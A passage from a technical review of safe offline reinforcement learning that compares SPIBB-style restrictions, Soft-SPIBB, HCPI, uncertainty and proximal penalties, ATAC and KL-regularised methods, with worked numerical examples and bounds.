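| $N_\wedge=3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 |
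| $N_\wedge=10$ | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 10.554 |
| $N_\wedge=100$ | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 10.074 |

At $N_\wedge=3$ the bootstrapped set is empty, so the algorithm matches Basic RL and picks the bad action. At $N_\wedge=10$ the set contains only the rare action, which keeps its 1% probability, and the other 99% goes to the occasional action. Any threshold from 5 to 94 gives the same policy. At $N_\wedge=100$ only the usual action is outside the set, so the policy is the same as the baseline.

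The best penalty setting reached 10.6, slightly more than 10.554, because it dropped the rare action altogether. But too large a penalty pushed the policy to the usual action, worth 10.0, which is below the baseline, whereas too high a threshold returns the baseline itself.

The size of the lucky estimate also affects the result under a penalty, but not under Πb-SPIBB. At $c=8$ the penalty narrowly rejected the rare action. If the five trials had averaged 13.3 instead of 13.0, the policy would have chosen that action and been worth 6.0. With $N_\wedge=10$, Πb-SPIBB would keep the rare action at 1% even if its estimate were a thousand.

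This protection disappears above the threshold. If the rare action had 11 trials that happened to average 13.0, Πb-SPIBB with $N_\wedge=10$ would give it all the probability, without adjusting for the small sample. R-MIN has the same weakness.

### What earlier states inherit

Πb-SPIBB never lowers an estimated value, so an inflated estimate can still travel backwards through the evaluation step. The restriction reduces its weight. Under Basic RL, an action leading to the three-action state inherits the full 13.0. Under Πb-SPIBB with $N_\wedge=10$ it inherits

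$$0.99\times10.5+0.01\times13.0=10.525,$$

which is close to the true 10.554.

An action's value can often be estimated well even if it leads to rarely visited states where the baseline puts most of its probability on poorly sampled actions. Suppose an action has 100 trials, which lead to 50 different states with two visits each, and the baseline always takes the same action in each of these states. Two trials are weak evidence about any one state, but the new policy will act as the baseline did in all 50, so the 100 recorded continuations together give a fair estimate of the first action's value. RaMDP with $\kappa=1$ would lower the value of each of the 50 states by at least 0.71, and the first action would lose nearly as much.

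Laroche and colleagues use this idea in their proof, treating a well-sampled action and the stretch of baseline behaviour that follows it as a single step whose outcomes are in the log. The argument holds only if the baseline itself produced the log. If another policy collected the data, the recorded continuations are not samples of what the new policy will do.

### Π≤b-SPIBB: allowing cuts but not increases

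Copying the baseline also copies its mistakes. In the example, the 1% that stays on the rare action causes a loss of 0.046. The loss would be larger if the baseline took several bad actions, each too rarely to leave the bootstrapped set.

Laroche and colleagues therefore tried a looser rule, $\pi(a\mid s)\le\pi_b(a\mid s)$ for every pair in the bootstrapped set. The resulting algorithm, Π≤b-SPIBB, can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. Its improvement step goes through the actions in a state from the highest estimated value to the lowest. An action in the bootstrapped set receives its baseline probability, or whatever probability is left if that is less. The first action outside the set receives all the remaining probability, and the step ends.

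An example with four actions from Laroche and colleagues shows the difference:

| Estimated value | Baseline | In bootstrapped set | Πb-SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Neither algorithm raises the probability of the last action, although it has the highest estimate. Π≤b-SPIBB also moves the first action's entire probability of 0.1 to the third. The estimated value of the state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 under Πb-SPIBB and 3.2 under Π≤b-SPIBB. Π≤b-SPIBB can improve on the baseline when a state has only one well-sampled action, by moving probability to that action, whereas Πb-SPIBB needs at least two.

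Cutting an action's probability can be a mistake, since a few unlucky trials can make a good action look bad. The freed probability goes either to an action with plenty of data or to one that the new policy still takes no more often than the baseline does, so the risk comes mostly from giving up a good action. This risk is small if the baseline took the action 1% of the time. It is larger in a state with 20 visits where the baseline chooses almost evenly between two actions, one tried 9 times and the other 11. With $N_\wedge=10$, Π≤b-SPIBB can then move nearly half of the probability based on nine trials.

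Cutting rarely tried actions tends to help when the baseline is reasonably good, because a good baseline mostly avoids an action for a reason. Laroche and colleagues found some support for this explanation on their five-by-five grid. Π≤b-SPIBB did better than Πb-SPIBB when the baseline had produced the log, but slightly worse when the log came from a uniformly random policy, whose counts did not reflect the baseline's preferences. Π≤b-SPIBB lacks the safety theorem of the stricter Πb-SPIBB. It may also be the worse choice for someone who plans to deploy the new policy, collect another log and train again, because the policy stops trying the actions it has cut, so their counts never grow.

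In the three-action example, Π≤b-SPIBB gives the same policies as Πb-SPIBB at all three thresholds, because the rare action has the highest estimated value and the algorithm therefore doesn't lower its probability. Removing a dangerous action with a high estimated value requires information beyond the rewards in the log. Galesloot and colleagues add this information through a shield. They first remove all unsafe actions from the baseline and redistribute their probability evenly over the safe ones. Then they add the unsafe pairs to the bootstrapped set, however often these occur in the log. The new policy copies the shielded baseline for those pairs, so it gives them probability zero.

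### Soft-SPIBB: a budget for change

A hard threshold lets the policy change completely at 11 trials and not at all at 10. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget $\epsilon$ for the total change in each state. In their algorithm, Soft-SPIBB, the policy must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\;\le\;\epsilon$$

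for every state $s$. The error term $e(s,a)$ is large for rarely tried actions, which makes it expensive to change their probabilities. Moving a probability $m$ from one action to another changes both, so it costs $m$ times the sum of their error terms.

One of the error terms that Nadjahi and colleagues use is

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|}{\delta}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. It has the same $1/\sqrt N$ shape as the RaMDP penalty. With 50 states, four actions and $\delta=1$ it comes to about $3.46/\sqrt N$. A budget of $\epsilon=2$ then allows a policy to move all its probability between two actions with 12 trials each, half of it between two actions with three trials each, and 29% between two actions with one trial each. (A $\delta$ of 1 means no statistical confidence at all, so here the formula only sets the scale.)

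Πb-SPIBB is the special case of Soft-SPIBB in which the error term is infinite for pairs in the bootstrapped set and $\epsilon/2$ for all others. The absolute changes to the action probabilities in a state add up to at most 2, so changes among the well-sampled actions never exceed the budget $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$, Soft-SPIBB copies the baseline wherever error terms are positive, and with an unlimited budget it becomes Basic RL.

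The improvement step now has to find the policy with the highest estimated value that stays within the budget. Nadjahi and colleagues do this in two ways. Exact-Soft-SPIBB introduces an auxiliary variable for the size of each change, which turns the task in each state into a linear program, and solves it with the simplex algorithm. Approx-Soft-SPIBB works greedily. It takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the action with the largest gain per unit of error,

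$$\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,a^-)}{e(s,a)},$$

where $a^-$ is the action that loses probability. It then moves on to the next-worst action, until it has spent the budget or reached the best action. Because the greedy step can make the policy cycle, the algorithm accepts a new policy only if it raises the estimated value. Approx-Soft-SPIBB took about twice as long as Basic RL on a grid task, and less time than Πb-SPIBB. Scholl and colleagues ran into numerical problems with the exact version and left it out of their experiments.

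In the three-action example, take the simpler error term $1/\sqrt N$ and a budget of 0.05. The error terms are 0.05 for the usual action, 0.103 for the occasional one and 0.447 for the rare one. Moving probability from the usual to the rare action promises a gain of 3.0 at a cost of 0.497, or about 6.0 per unit of budget. Moving it to the occasional action promises 0.5 at a cost of 0.153, or about 3.3 per unit. Soft-SPIBB therefore spends the whole budget on the wrong action, moving

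$$\frac{0.05}{0.497}\approx0.10$$

of the probability to it. The policy is then worth about 9.67, which is 0.40 less than the baseline.

In this example, every positive budget makes the policy worse than the baseline, and a budget of about 0.50 is enough to move all the probability to the rare action. The hard threshold is better over a wide range of settings because it forbids any increase in the rare action's probability. But setting the threshold too low reduces the policy's value by 4.07 all at once, while the loss from the soft budget grows gradually. The result also depends on how misleading the estimate is. If the five trials had averaged 11.5, the occasional action would offer a larger estimated gain per unit of budget, and the same budget of 0.05 would produce a policy worth about 10.27.

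### Why a budget is still a restriction

Soft-SPIBB differs from a penalty because no estimated gain can enlarge its budget, although it does weigh gains against error terms when allocating that budget. Even if the five lucky trials had averaged a million, the rare action would still receive only 0.10 more probability than under the baseline, and the loss would still be 0.40.

A penalty version of the rule would drop the limit and subtract $\lambda$ times the same weighted distance from the estimated value. At $\lambda=7$, the rare action's gain of 6.0 per unit would be smaller than the penalty, and the policy would stay at the baseline. At $\lambda=5$, the gain would exceed the penalty, so all 0.80 of the usual action's probability would move to the rare action, giving a policy with a value of about 6.87. For any fixed $\lambda$, a sufficiently inflated estimate leads to the same shift.

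The protection applies to each state separately. A policy can lose up to the allowed amount in every state it visits, and these losses add up over a long episode.

### Two variants from 2022

Scholl and colleagues showed that the safety proof for Soft-SPIBB rests on an assumption that does not hold in general, and they proposed two variants. The first, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and adds a second condition. Let $\hat Q_{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ be the average return that the log records after action $a$ in state $s$. The new policy must then satisfy

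$$\sum_a \hat Q_{\mathcal D}(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\sum_a \hat Q_{\mathcal D}(s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)$$

in every state. In other words, judged by the returns that the baseline actually collected, the new choice of action must look no worse than the old one. With this condition Scholl and colleagues could prove a safety guarantee.

The condition can block improvements that require two changes at once. Suppose one action leads to a state where the baseline usually chooses badly, so the returns recorded after it average 4, while those after the only alternative average 6. On the estimated model, a policy that takes the first action and then chooses well would earn 9. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB still cannot make the first action more likely, because the recorded returns include the baseline's bad choices. Nadjahi and colleagues had considered a similar condition, computed from the estimated model,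 and described it as strong and conservative. They noted that their own algorithms satisfy it if they stop after one improvement step.

However, the condition does not protect against recorded returns that are high by luck. In the three-action example, the rare action's average recorded return is the same misleading 13.0, so moving probability to it satisfies the condition, and the policy is again worth 9.67.

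The second variant, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, charges the budget only for increases:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\max\{0,\;\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\}\;\le\;\epsilon .$$

The new rule applies the idea of Π≤b-SPIBB to the soft budget, and like Π≤b-SPIBB it has no safety proof. Suppose the baseline takes one action 4% of the time, with 4 trials in the log, and another 96% of the time, with about 100 trials. With error terms of $1/\sqrt N$, moving the 4% to the second action uses $0.04\times(0.5+0.1)=0.024$ of the budget under the original rule. Under the new rule it uses only $0.04\times0.1=0.004$, so the policy can abandon a rare action that looks bad while using very little of the budget.

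The same $\epsilon$ is looser under the new rule, because taking probability away from an action no longer counts towards it. In the three-action example, a budget of 0.05 now allows the policy to move 0.11 of probability to the rare action, which gives it a value of about 9.63. If all error terms in a state are equal, every change uses exactly half as much of the budget as before. This may be why Scholl and colleagues, who tuned each method separately, ended up with half the budget for this variant on both of their benchmarks. Halving the budget in the example raises the policy's value to about 9.85.

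### When copying the baseline wastes evidence

With $N_\wedge=10$, a hard restriction copies the baseline in every state that appears at most ten times in the log, because no action can be tried more often than its state is visited. This can waste strong evidence. Suppose the baseline chooses evenly between two actions whose true values are 5 and 8, and the log contains five trials of each, with averages of 4.0 and 9.0. Both actions are in the bootstrapped set, so Πb-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB both return the baseline, which earns 6.5. A penalty of $c/\sqrt N$ lowers both estimates by the same amount, so for any $c$ the policy takes the better action and earns 8. Soft-SPIBB with a budget of 0.05 earns about 6.67.

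Some penalties give no basis for choosing between the two actions. R-MIN with a threshold of 10, for example, would assign both the same lowest value.

The worse action could also have done better in the trials. Suppose that this happens in 10% of logs and that every log contains five trials of each action. The penalty then earns 8 in 90% of logs and 5 in the rest, an average of 7.7. The restriction earns 6.5 every time. The penalty has the higher mean, but its 1%-CVaR is 5, below the baseline, while the restriction's is 6.5. Scholl and colleagues reported the same pattern from their experiments, and here it follows from the rules alone. A stronger penalty would not remove the bad runs, because actions with equal counts get the same deduction at any strength.

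### HCPI: testing the finished policy

An older kind of restriction tests the policy as a whole rather than state by state. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced HCPI, in which the user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the baseline, and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of falling below it. The algorithm uses one fifth of the recorded trajectories to find a single candidate policy, then uses the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns no policy, and the baseline stays in place.

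The test data can be used to test only one candidate. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad policy, testing two candidates has up to a 10% chance of passing at least one bad policy, and a search through thousands would be almost certain to do so. To make the candidate more likely to pass, Thomas and colleagues can restrict the search to mixtures of a new policy and the initial one. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, a mixture with equal weights takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. Unlike the limit in Soft-SPIBB, this one does not depend on how often the action was tried.

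The test has to judge the candidate from trajectories that another policy produced. It does so by importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded return by

$$\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

Trajectories that the candidate policy would produce more often than the baseline get more weight. Each weight is the product, over all steps, of the candidate's probability for the recorded action divided by the baseline's, so it can vary widely. If the candidate gives every recorded action a probability of 0.9 and the baseline gives it 0.8, a 20-step trajectory has a weight of about 10.5. If the candidate gives even one recorded action a probability of zero, the weight is zero.

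HCPI therefore needs a lot of data even for a simple decision. In the three-action example, suppose the candidate always takes the occasional action and the lowest possible reward is zero. Only 19% of the recorded decisions count towards the estimate, each with a weight of 5.3. With 400 test decisions, the estimate is about 10.5, but the 95% lower bound from a t-test is about 8.7. HCPI would reject the candidate even though it is better than the baseline, and would need about 7,000 test decisions to accept it. Πb-SPIBB made almost the same change with 500 decisions in total, though without testing the finished policy.

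Thomas and colleagues saw this caution on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. With their strictest bound, 50 trajectories never led to a change of policy, while 900 were enough for an improvement. Laroche and colleagues used the less strict t-test in their own version, and found the best compromise between average performance and safety at a confidence level of only 10%. HCPI has two advantages over SPIBB. It doesn't need an estimated model, so it also works when there are too many states to count, and its final test applies to any candidate policy, whatever algorithm produced it. But Scholl and colleagues left it out of their comparison because earlier experiments had shown it could not compete with many newer methods.

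## The theoretical case that penalties are better

In the examples so far, penalties work better on some logs and restrictions on others. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) derive limits on how far a learned policy can fall short of the optimal one. They conclude that, in general, uncertainty penalties are strictly better than penalties on distance from the data, and predict that distance-based methods will become obsolete.

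### One large overestimate does more harm than many underestimates

An offline algorithm cannot maximise the true performance $\rho(\pi)$, so it maximises an estimate $\hat\rho(\pi)$. Let $\pi_*$ be the policy with the highest true performance and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimate. Buckman and colleagues prove that

$$\rho(\pi_*)-\rho(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\min_\pi\Big\{[\rho(\pi_*)-\rho(\pi)]+[\rho(\pi)-\hat\rho(\pi)]\Big\}+\max_\pi\big[\hat\rho(\pi)-\rho(\pi)\big].$$

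The minimum is small if at least one good policy's estimate is not much too low. The maximum is the largest overestimate of any policy, so a single large overestimate makes it large. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 and a thousand others are worth 5. If the estimates for all thousand are too low by 4, the algorithm still picks the best policy. But if the estimate for just one of them is too high by 6, the algorithm picks that one and loses 5.

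Buckman and colleagues illustrate the problem with one state and 1,000 actions. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the log contains 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 actions each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and have a single trial each. About ten of those single trials happen to be rewarded, so those actions have an estimated value of 1, while the good action's estimate is about 0.99. Basic RL therefore almost always picks a bad action, with an expected reward of 0.01. Subtracting $1/\sqrt N$ leaves the good action at about 0.98 and every other action at 0 or below, so the penalised policy picks the good action and has an expected reward of 0.99. Πb-SPIBB with $N_\wedge=10$ also avoids basic RL's failure. If the baseline's probabilities match the log, the new policy keeps the 9% that the baseline spreads over the other 999 actions, and its expected reward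 is about 0.90.

Large problems are probably more like this example than they seem. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, most policies are bad, and a log contains little information about most of them. The policy with the most inflated estimate is therefore likely to be bad.

### Bounds for two kinds of penalty

Let $u(s,a)$ be an upper limit on the error that the estimated model introduces in one evaluation step, valid for all state-action pairs at once with probability $1-\delta$. With visit counts, a standard inequality gives a limit proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. Adding up the discounted limits along the route that a policy takes through the estimated model gives $U(\pi)$, which limits the total error in that policy's estimated performance. For Basic RL, the general bound becomes

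$$\min_\pi\{\rho(\pi_*)-\rho(\pi)+U(\pi)\}+\max_\pi U(\pi).$$

An uncertainty-aware algorithm subtracts $\alpha u$ in every evaluation step, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Its bound is

$$\min_\pi\{\rho(\pi_*)-\rho(\pi)+(1+\alpha)\,U(\pi)\}+(1-\alpha)\max_\pi U(\pi).$$

At $\alpha=1$ the maximum disappears, so the log only has to cover one good policy well, rather than every policy, as Basic RL requires.

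What Buckman and colleagues call a proximal algorithm subtracts a charge for distance from the data instead. The distance in a state is the total variation, which is the amount of probability one has to move to turn the action frequencies in the log into the new policy. The algorithm multiplies this distance by $\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. If $D(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of these charges at $\alpha=1$, the bound is

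$$\min_\pi\{\rho(\pi_*)-\rho(\pi)+U(\pi)+\alpha D(\pi)\}+\max_\pi\{U(\pi)-\alpha D(\pi)\}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the maximum is no larger than the uncertainty about the baseline, but the penalty is so large that the policy never changes. With rewards between 0 and 1, moving a probability $m$ to another action raises the estimated value by at most $m/(1-\gamma)$ and adds a penalty of $\alpha m/(1-\gamma)^2$. Once $\alpha$ reaches $1-\gamma$, the penalty is at least as large as any gain, so the algorithm copies the logged behaviour. With $\gamma=0.99$ this happens at $\alpha=0.01$.

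### Turning an uncertainty penalty into a distance penalty

Buckman and colleagues then show that the proximal penalty is a crude version of the uncertainty penalty. Let $w(s,a)$ be the accumulated uncertainty from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the baseline from then on. The derivation has three steps:

1. Write the uncertainty of the new policy as the baseline's uncertainty plus a correction for every state the new policy visits. The correction is $\sum_a[\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)]\,w(s,a)$, and this step is exact.
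2. Drop the negative terms, which give the policy credit for leaving uncertain actions, and replace every remaining $w$ by its largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The remaining probability differences add up to the total variation.
3. Drop the baseline's own uncertainty, because it is the same whichever new policy the algorithm considers. What remains is $D(\pi)$.

The second step discards all the information in the log about individual actions. In the example with three actions and a penalty of $8/\sqrt N$, moving all the probability from the usual action (400 trials) to the occasional one (95 trials) adds 0.42 of uncertainty for an estimated gain of 0.5. Moving it to the rare action (5 trials) adds 3.18 for an estimated gain of 3.0. The uncertainty penalty therefore allows the good move and prevents the bad one. A proximal penalty is the same for both moves, so any proximal penalty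 small enough to allow the good move also allows the bad one.

Buckman and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-aware algorithms are strictly better, because a tighter $u$ can always replace the worst possible value. This conclusion ranks the algorithms by their guarantees. An algorithm with a tighter upper limit on its loss does not necessarily have a smaller loss on a particular logged dataset.

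In this derivation, the policy also returns to the baseline as the proximal penalty grows, because the penalty applies only to departures from the baseline. A plain uncertainty penalty with $u$ set to its worst possible value would deduct the same amount from every policy, which is no different from Basic RL.

### The grid and the Atari games

Buckman and colleagues compared Basic RL, imitation of the log and both penalties on an eight-by-eight grid, where moves go in a random direction with probability 0.2. In one experiment, the log had 2,000 transitions and the policy that collected it ranged from random to optimal. In another, the collecting policy acted at random half the time and the log grew from 1 to 200,000 transitions. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the results agreed qualitatively with the theory. The uncertainty penalty did best and approached the optimum as the log grew. The proximal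 penalty improved somewhat on imitation but did not approach the optimum.

These averages don't show which method had the worse bad runs. The penalties were also far smaller than those in the bounds. On this grid, with 95% confidence, the full uncertainty penalty would be about $215/\sqrt N$, capped at 100. A pair with eight trials, roughly the average in the smaller log, would have 76 subtracted from a value that can't exceed 100. Buckman and colleagues combined the constants into $\alpha$ and set it to 1 after a manual search, which gives a penalty of $1/\sqrt N$. As with RaMDP, the experiment supports the shape of the penalty but not the guarantee.

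Buckman and colleagues also trained neural networks on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with logs of 500,000 transitions from four games. Basic RL did well on varied data and badly on data from a near-optimal policy, while imitation did better the closer the collecting policy was to optimal. The proximal penalty mostly combined the strengths of both, but in Freeway it barely improved on imitation even where Basic RL was nearly optimal. Each result is an average of three runs. The experiment could not test their ranking because it included no uncertainty-aware algorithm, as they knew of no valid uncertainty estimate for neural networks.

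They nevertheless advised researchers not to focus on proximal algorithms and expected better neural uncertainty estimates to make these algorithms obsolete. That has not happened. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still lists policy constraints and pessimistic value estimates as the two dominant ideas in offline reinforcement learning, alongside methods that combine them. New proximal methods also continue to appear. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, keeps a standard ensemble for the value estimates and changes only the term that ties the policy to the data.

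### Why the argument misses SPIBB

Buckman and colleagues classify SPIBB as a proximal method whose distance penalty is a hard constraint. Their main objection to such methods is that the penalty remains no matter how much data there is. But SPIBB stops restricting the policy in a state once every action there has been tried more than $N_\wedge$ times.

The three-action example shows the difference when the log grows from 500 decisions to 50,000 and the estimates become accurate. The proximal penalty in the table is 3.5 per unit of probability moved, because with a penalty below 3 the policy would shift towards the action whose value is overestimated by chance in the small log.

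| Method | True value, 500 decisions | True value, 50,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty, $c=8$ | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Πb-SPIBB, $N_\wedge=10$ | 10.554 | 10.6 |
| Proximal penalty, charge 3.5 | 10.074 | 10.12 |

With the larger log, Πb-SPIBB reaches the optimum, but the proximal penalty still leaves 80% of the probability on the usual action because switching to the occasional one gains only 0.6 per unit.

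Buckman and colleagues consider a distance penalty that fades with more data, but argue that a principled version would need an uncertainty estimate, "at which point we may as well just use an uncertainty-aware algorithm." Their theorems don't support that conclusion. Both families of algorithms they study subtract a penalty from the values, so the theorems compare a penalty that uses uncertainty with one that ignores it. The theorems don't cover a method that uses visit counts to restrict the policy without changing the values. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' table, the theorems compare columns, while penalties and restrictions are in different rows.

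The ranking also depends on valid uncertainty estimates, which means $u$ has to exceed the real error for every state-action pair at once. The maximum in the bound makes this demanding, because if $u$ is far too small for even one pair with an inflated value, the penalty there is too weak and the large overestimate remains. Buckman and colleagues think that using ensemble disagreement for this purpose has a weak theoretical basis. Brandfonbrener and colleagues later tested both safeguards with imperfect uncertainty estimates.

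### When a penalty and a restriction give the same policy

If the action values are fixed, a limit on distance and a charge for distance can lead to the same policy. Take as the distance the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log[\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)]$. For every limit $\epsilon>0$ on this distance, there is a multiplier $\lambda$ such that the policy with the highest estimated value within the limit also maximises

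$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b).$$

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) gives the solution for $\lambda>0$ as a new policy proportional to $\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, which raises or lowers each action's baseline probability according to its value.

The match is looser with other distances. Under Soft-SPIBB's weighted distance, the multiplier that corresponds to the budget of 0.05 in the three-action example is about 6.03. At this multiplier, the gain from moving probability to the rare action equals the penalty, so the penalised objective has the same value whether the policy moves nothing, 0.10 or all 0.80, whereas the budget gives only 0.10. A hard rule like Πb-SPIBB corresponds to a penalty on changing the probabilities of bootstrapped actions, provided the penalty exceeds the largest estimated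 gain. In the example with $N_\wedge=10$, any penalty above 2.5 per unit is large enough.

In practice, nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, and it differs from state to state. Suppose the baseline chooses evenly between two actions and the limit on the KL divergence is 0.1. The policy can then choose the better-looking action at most about 72% of the time, however large the gap in estimated value. The multiplier that produces the same policy is 1.06 if the estimated values differ by 1, and 10.6 if they differ by 10. A penalty with $\lambda=1.06$ everywhere would give the better-looking action 72% in the first case and 99.99% in the second, and a difference of 10 may be large because the estimate is wrong. The multiplier would also have to change during training, as the action values change.

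*Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) accordingly describes penalties as usually less strict than constraints, and notes that methods often add a constraint to a penalty. In an experiment on robot control from images, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that an uncertainty penalty was not enough for safety, and that adding a filter that overrides the policy worked better. Safety here meant avoiding hazards rather than matching a baseline. The filter acted on a policy already trained with the penalty, so the result favours combining the two.

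Penalties also differ from restrictions when the evaluation step includes the distance penalty in the value update, as in BRAC-v, a method described in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the example with a difference of 1, the new policy's estimated value is 0.22 above the baseline's, but the penalty subtracts 0.11. Earlier states therefore receive the full 0.22 gain under a restriction but only 0.11 under this penalty, so the two methods can choose different routes even though they act identically in this state.

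At their strongest settings, a restriction or a distance penalty returns the baseline policy, whereas an uncertainty penalty favours the action with the most data, even if that action is worse than the baseline.

### Penalising the gain over the baseline

Pessimism about the difference between the new policy and the baseline can repair this fallback without a hard restriction. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this relative pessimism in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It resembles the robust baseline regret of Petrik and colleagues, which compares both policies in the same possible environment, but it also works with neural networks.

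Their algorithm, ATAC, is a game between a policy and a critic, the network that estimates action values. For each policy $\pi$, the critic looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\rm log}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f),$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ would take and $f(s,a)$ is the value of the recorded action. The term $\mathcal E$ measures how badly $f$ violates the evaluation equation on the recorded data. The critic therefore searches for values that fit the log but make the new policy look as poor as possible next to the baseline. The policy then maximises the expected difference under those values. A smaller $\beta$ gives the critic more freedom, so it means more pessimism. At $\beta=0$ the critic ignores the rewards and ATAC imitates the baseline.

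The safety proof starts from the fact that the true action values satisfy the evaluation equation, so the critic can choose them with $\mathcal E$ equal to zero. The critic's minimum is therefore at most the policy's true gain over the baseline, up to a constant factor. The baseline's gain over itself is zero under any critic, so a policy that maximises the worst-case gain must have a worst-case gain of at least zero, and hence a true gain of at least zero. This holds for every $\beta\ge0$, provided the critic can represent the true action values, the policy network can represent the baseline, and data are unlimited. With finite data, the policy may do slightly worse than the baseline, and the possible loss grows with $\beta$.

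A version of the three-action example shows the benefit and the price. Let each true value lie anywhere within $c/\sqrt N$ of its estimate. The worst-case gain over the baseline is then

$$\sum_a(\pi-\pi_b)\,\hat Q-c\sum_a\frac{|\pi-\pi_b|}{\sqrt N},$$

which is the penalty form of Soft-SPIBB. In this simple case, relative pessimism amounts to a charge for leaving the baseline, with a higher charge where data are scarce.

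| Strength | True value, penalty on each action | True value, penalty on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $c=5$ | 6.0 | 6.87 |
| $c=8$ | 10.6 | 10.074 |
| $c=12$ | 10.0 | 10.074 |

Relative pessimism always returns the baseline when $c$ is above about 6, so setting $c$ too high does no damage. But it misses the improvement that the ordinary penalty produces at $c=8$. It also fails at $c=5$, because the rare action's estimate is off by 7 and the assumed error is only 2.2.

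Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a standard collection of logs for offline learning. On one log from a simulated one-legged robot, ATAC beat the baseline for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, whereas a version with ordinary pessimism did so only in a narrow range. On another log from the same robot, which mixes medium and expert data, the baseline scored 64.7, ATAC 111.9 and the ordinary version 46.5, even though Cheng and colleagues had tuned $\beta$ separately for each version in the simulator. These are medians over ten runs, so they reveal almost nothing about the worst 1%.

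The proven guarantee did not hold on every log. On demonstrations by people, ATAC scored far below the baseline even with a well-tuned $\beta$. In one task, moving an object with a robot hand, the baseline scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1. The other offline algorithms in the comparison did no better. The policy network may have been unable to reproduce what the people did, which would violate one of the proof's assumptions.

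### Combining distance and uncertainty

Recent theoretical work has mostly been about whether a method that already penalises distance from a reference policy also needs an uncertainty penalty. Hao and colleagues analyse Q-learning, which updates action values one transition at a time, with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ over episodes of $H$ steps. Without an uncertainty penalty, their bound on the amount of data needed contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\lambda}$. For 20 steps and $\lambda=10$, this is $e^{42}$, or more than $10^{18}$. Adding an uncertainty penalty removes the factor from the bound. Both results are upper bounds, so the factor's size may partly reflect the method of proof.

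Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that the distance penalty alone can fail. In Liu's example, the reference policy collects the data, one state has very many rarely tried actions, and $\lambda$ is small. Optimising the estimated model can then lose a constant fraction of the largest possible return, and adding an uncertainty penalty prevents this. The example resembles the one with 1,000 actions and supports Buckman and colleagues' central point that distance alone is a poor substitute for uncertainty.

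Some results point the other way. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) prove in *Beyond Pessimism* that, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a KL penalty alone is enough for the error to shrink in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ samples, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of earlier pessimistic methods. Liu also cites a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues that, for problems with a single decision, the greedy choice is as good in the worst case over all possible problems as any rule that adjusts the estimates for confidence. Pessimism does better on problems where the log covers a good policy, a condition that the bound of Buckman and colleagues also requires.

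In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) keep a KL penalty but shrink each action's estimated advantage towards zero when that estimate is uncertain. If all actions are equally uncertain, their rule reduces to the plain KL penalty, much as the proximal penalty follows from a uniform worst case. Their rule did best in a test of policy iteration on 20 grids with artificial noise in the action values, where subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation did not help. But the noise was redrawn every round, so a lucky estimate soon disappeared. In a fixed log, a lucky estimate stays, and shrinking alone would still raise the probability of an action whose few trials went well.

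None of these results shows whether an uncertainty penalty is better than a restriction based on visit counts. Their KL penalties depend on distance, regardless of the evidence. Hao et al. and Liu also measure success by the return minus the KL penalty, rather than by comparing the return with the baseline's.

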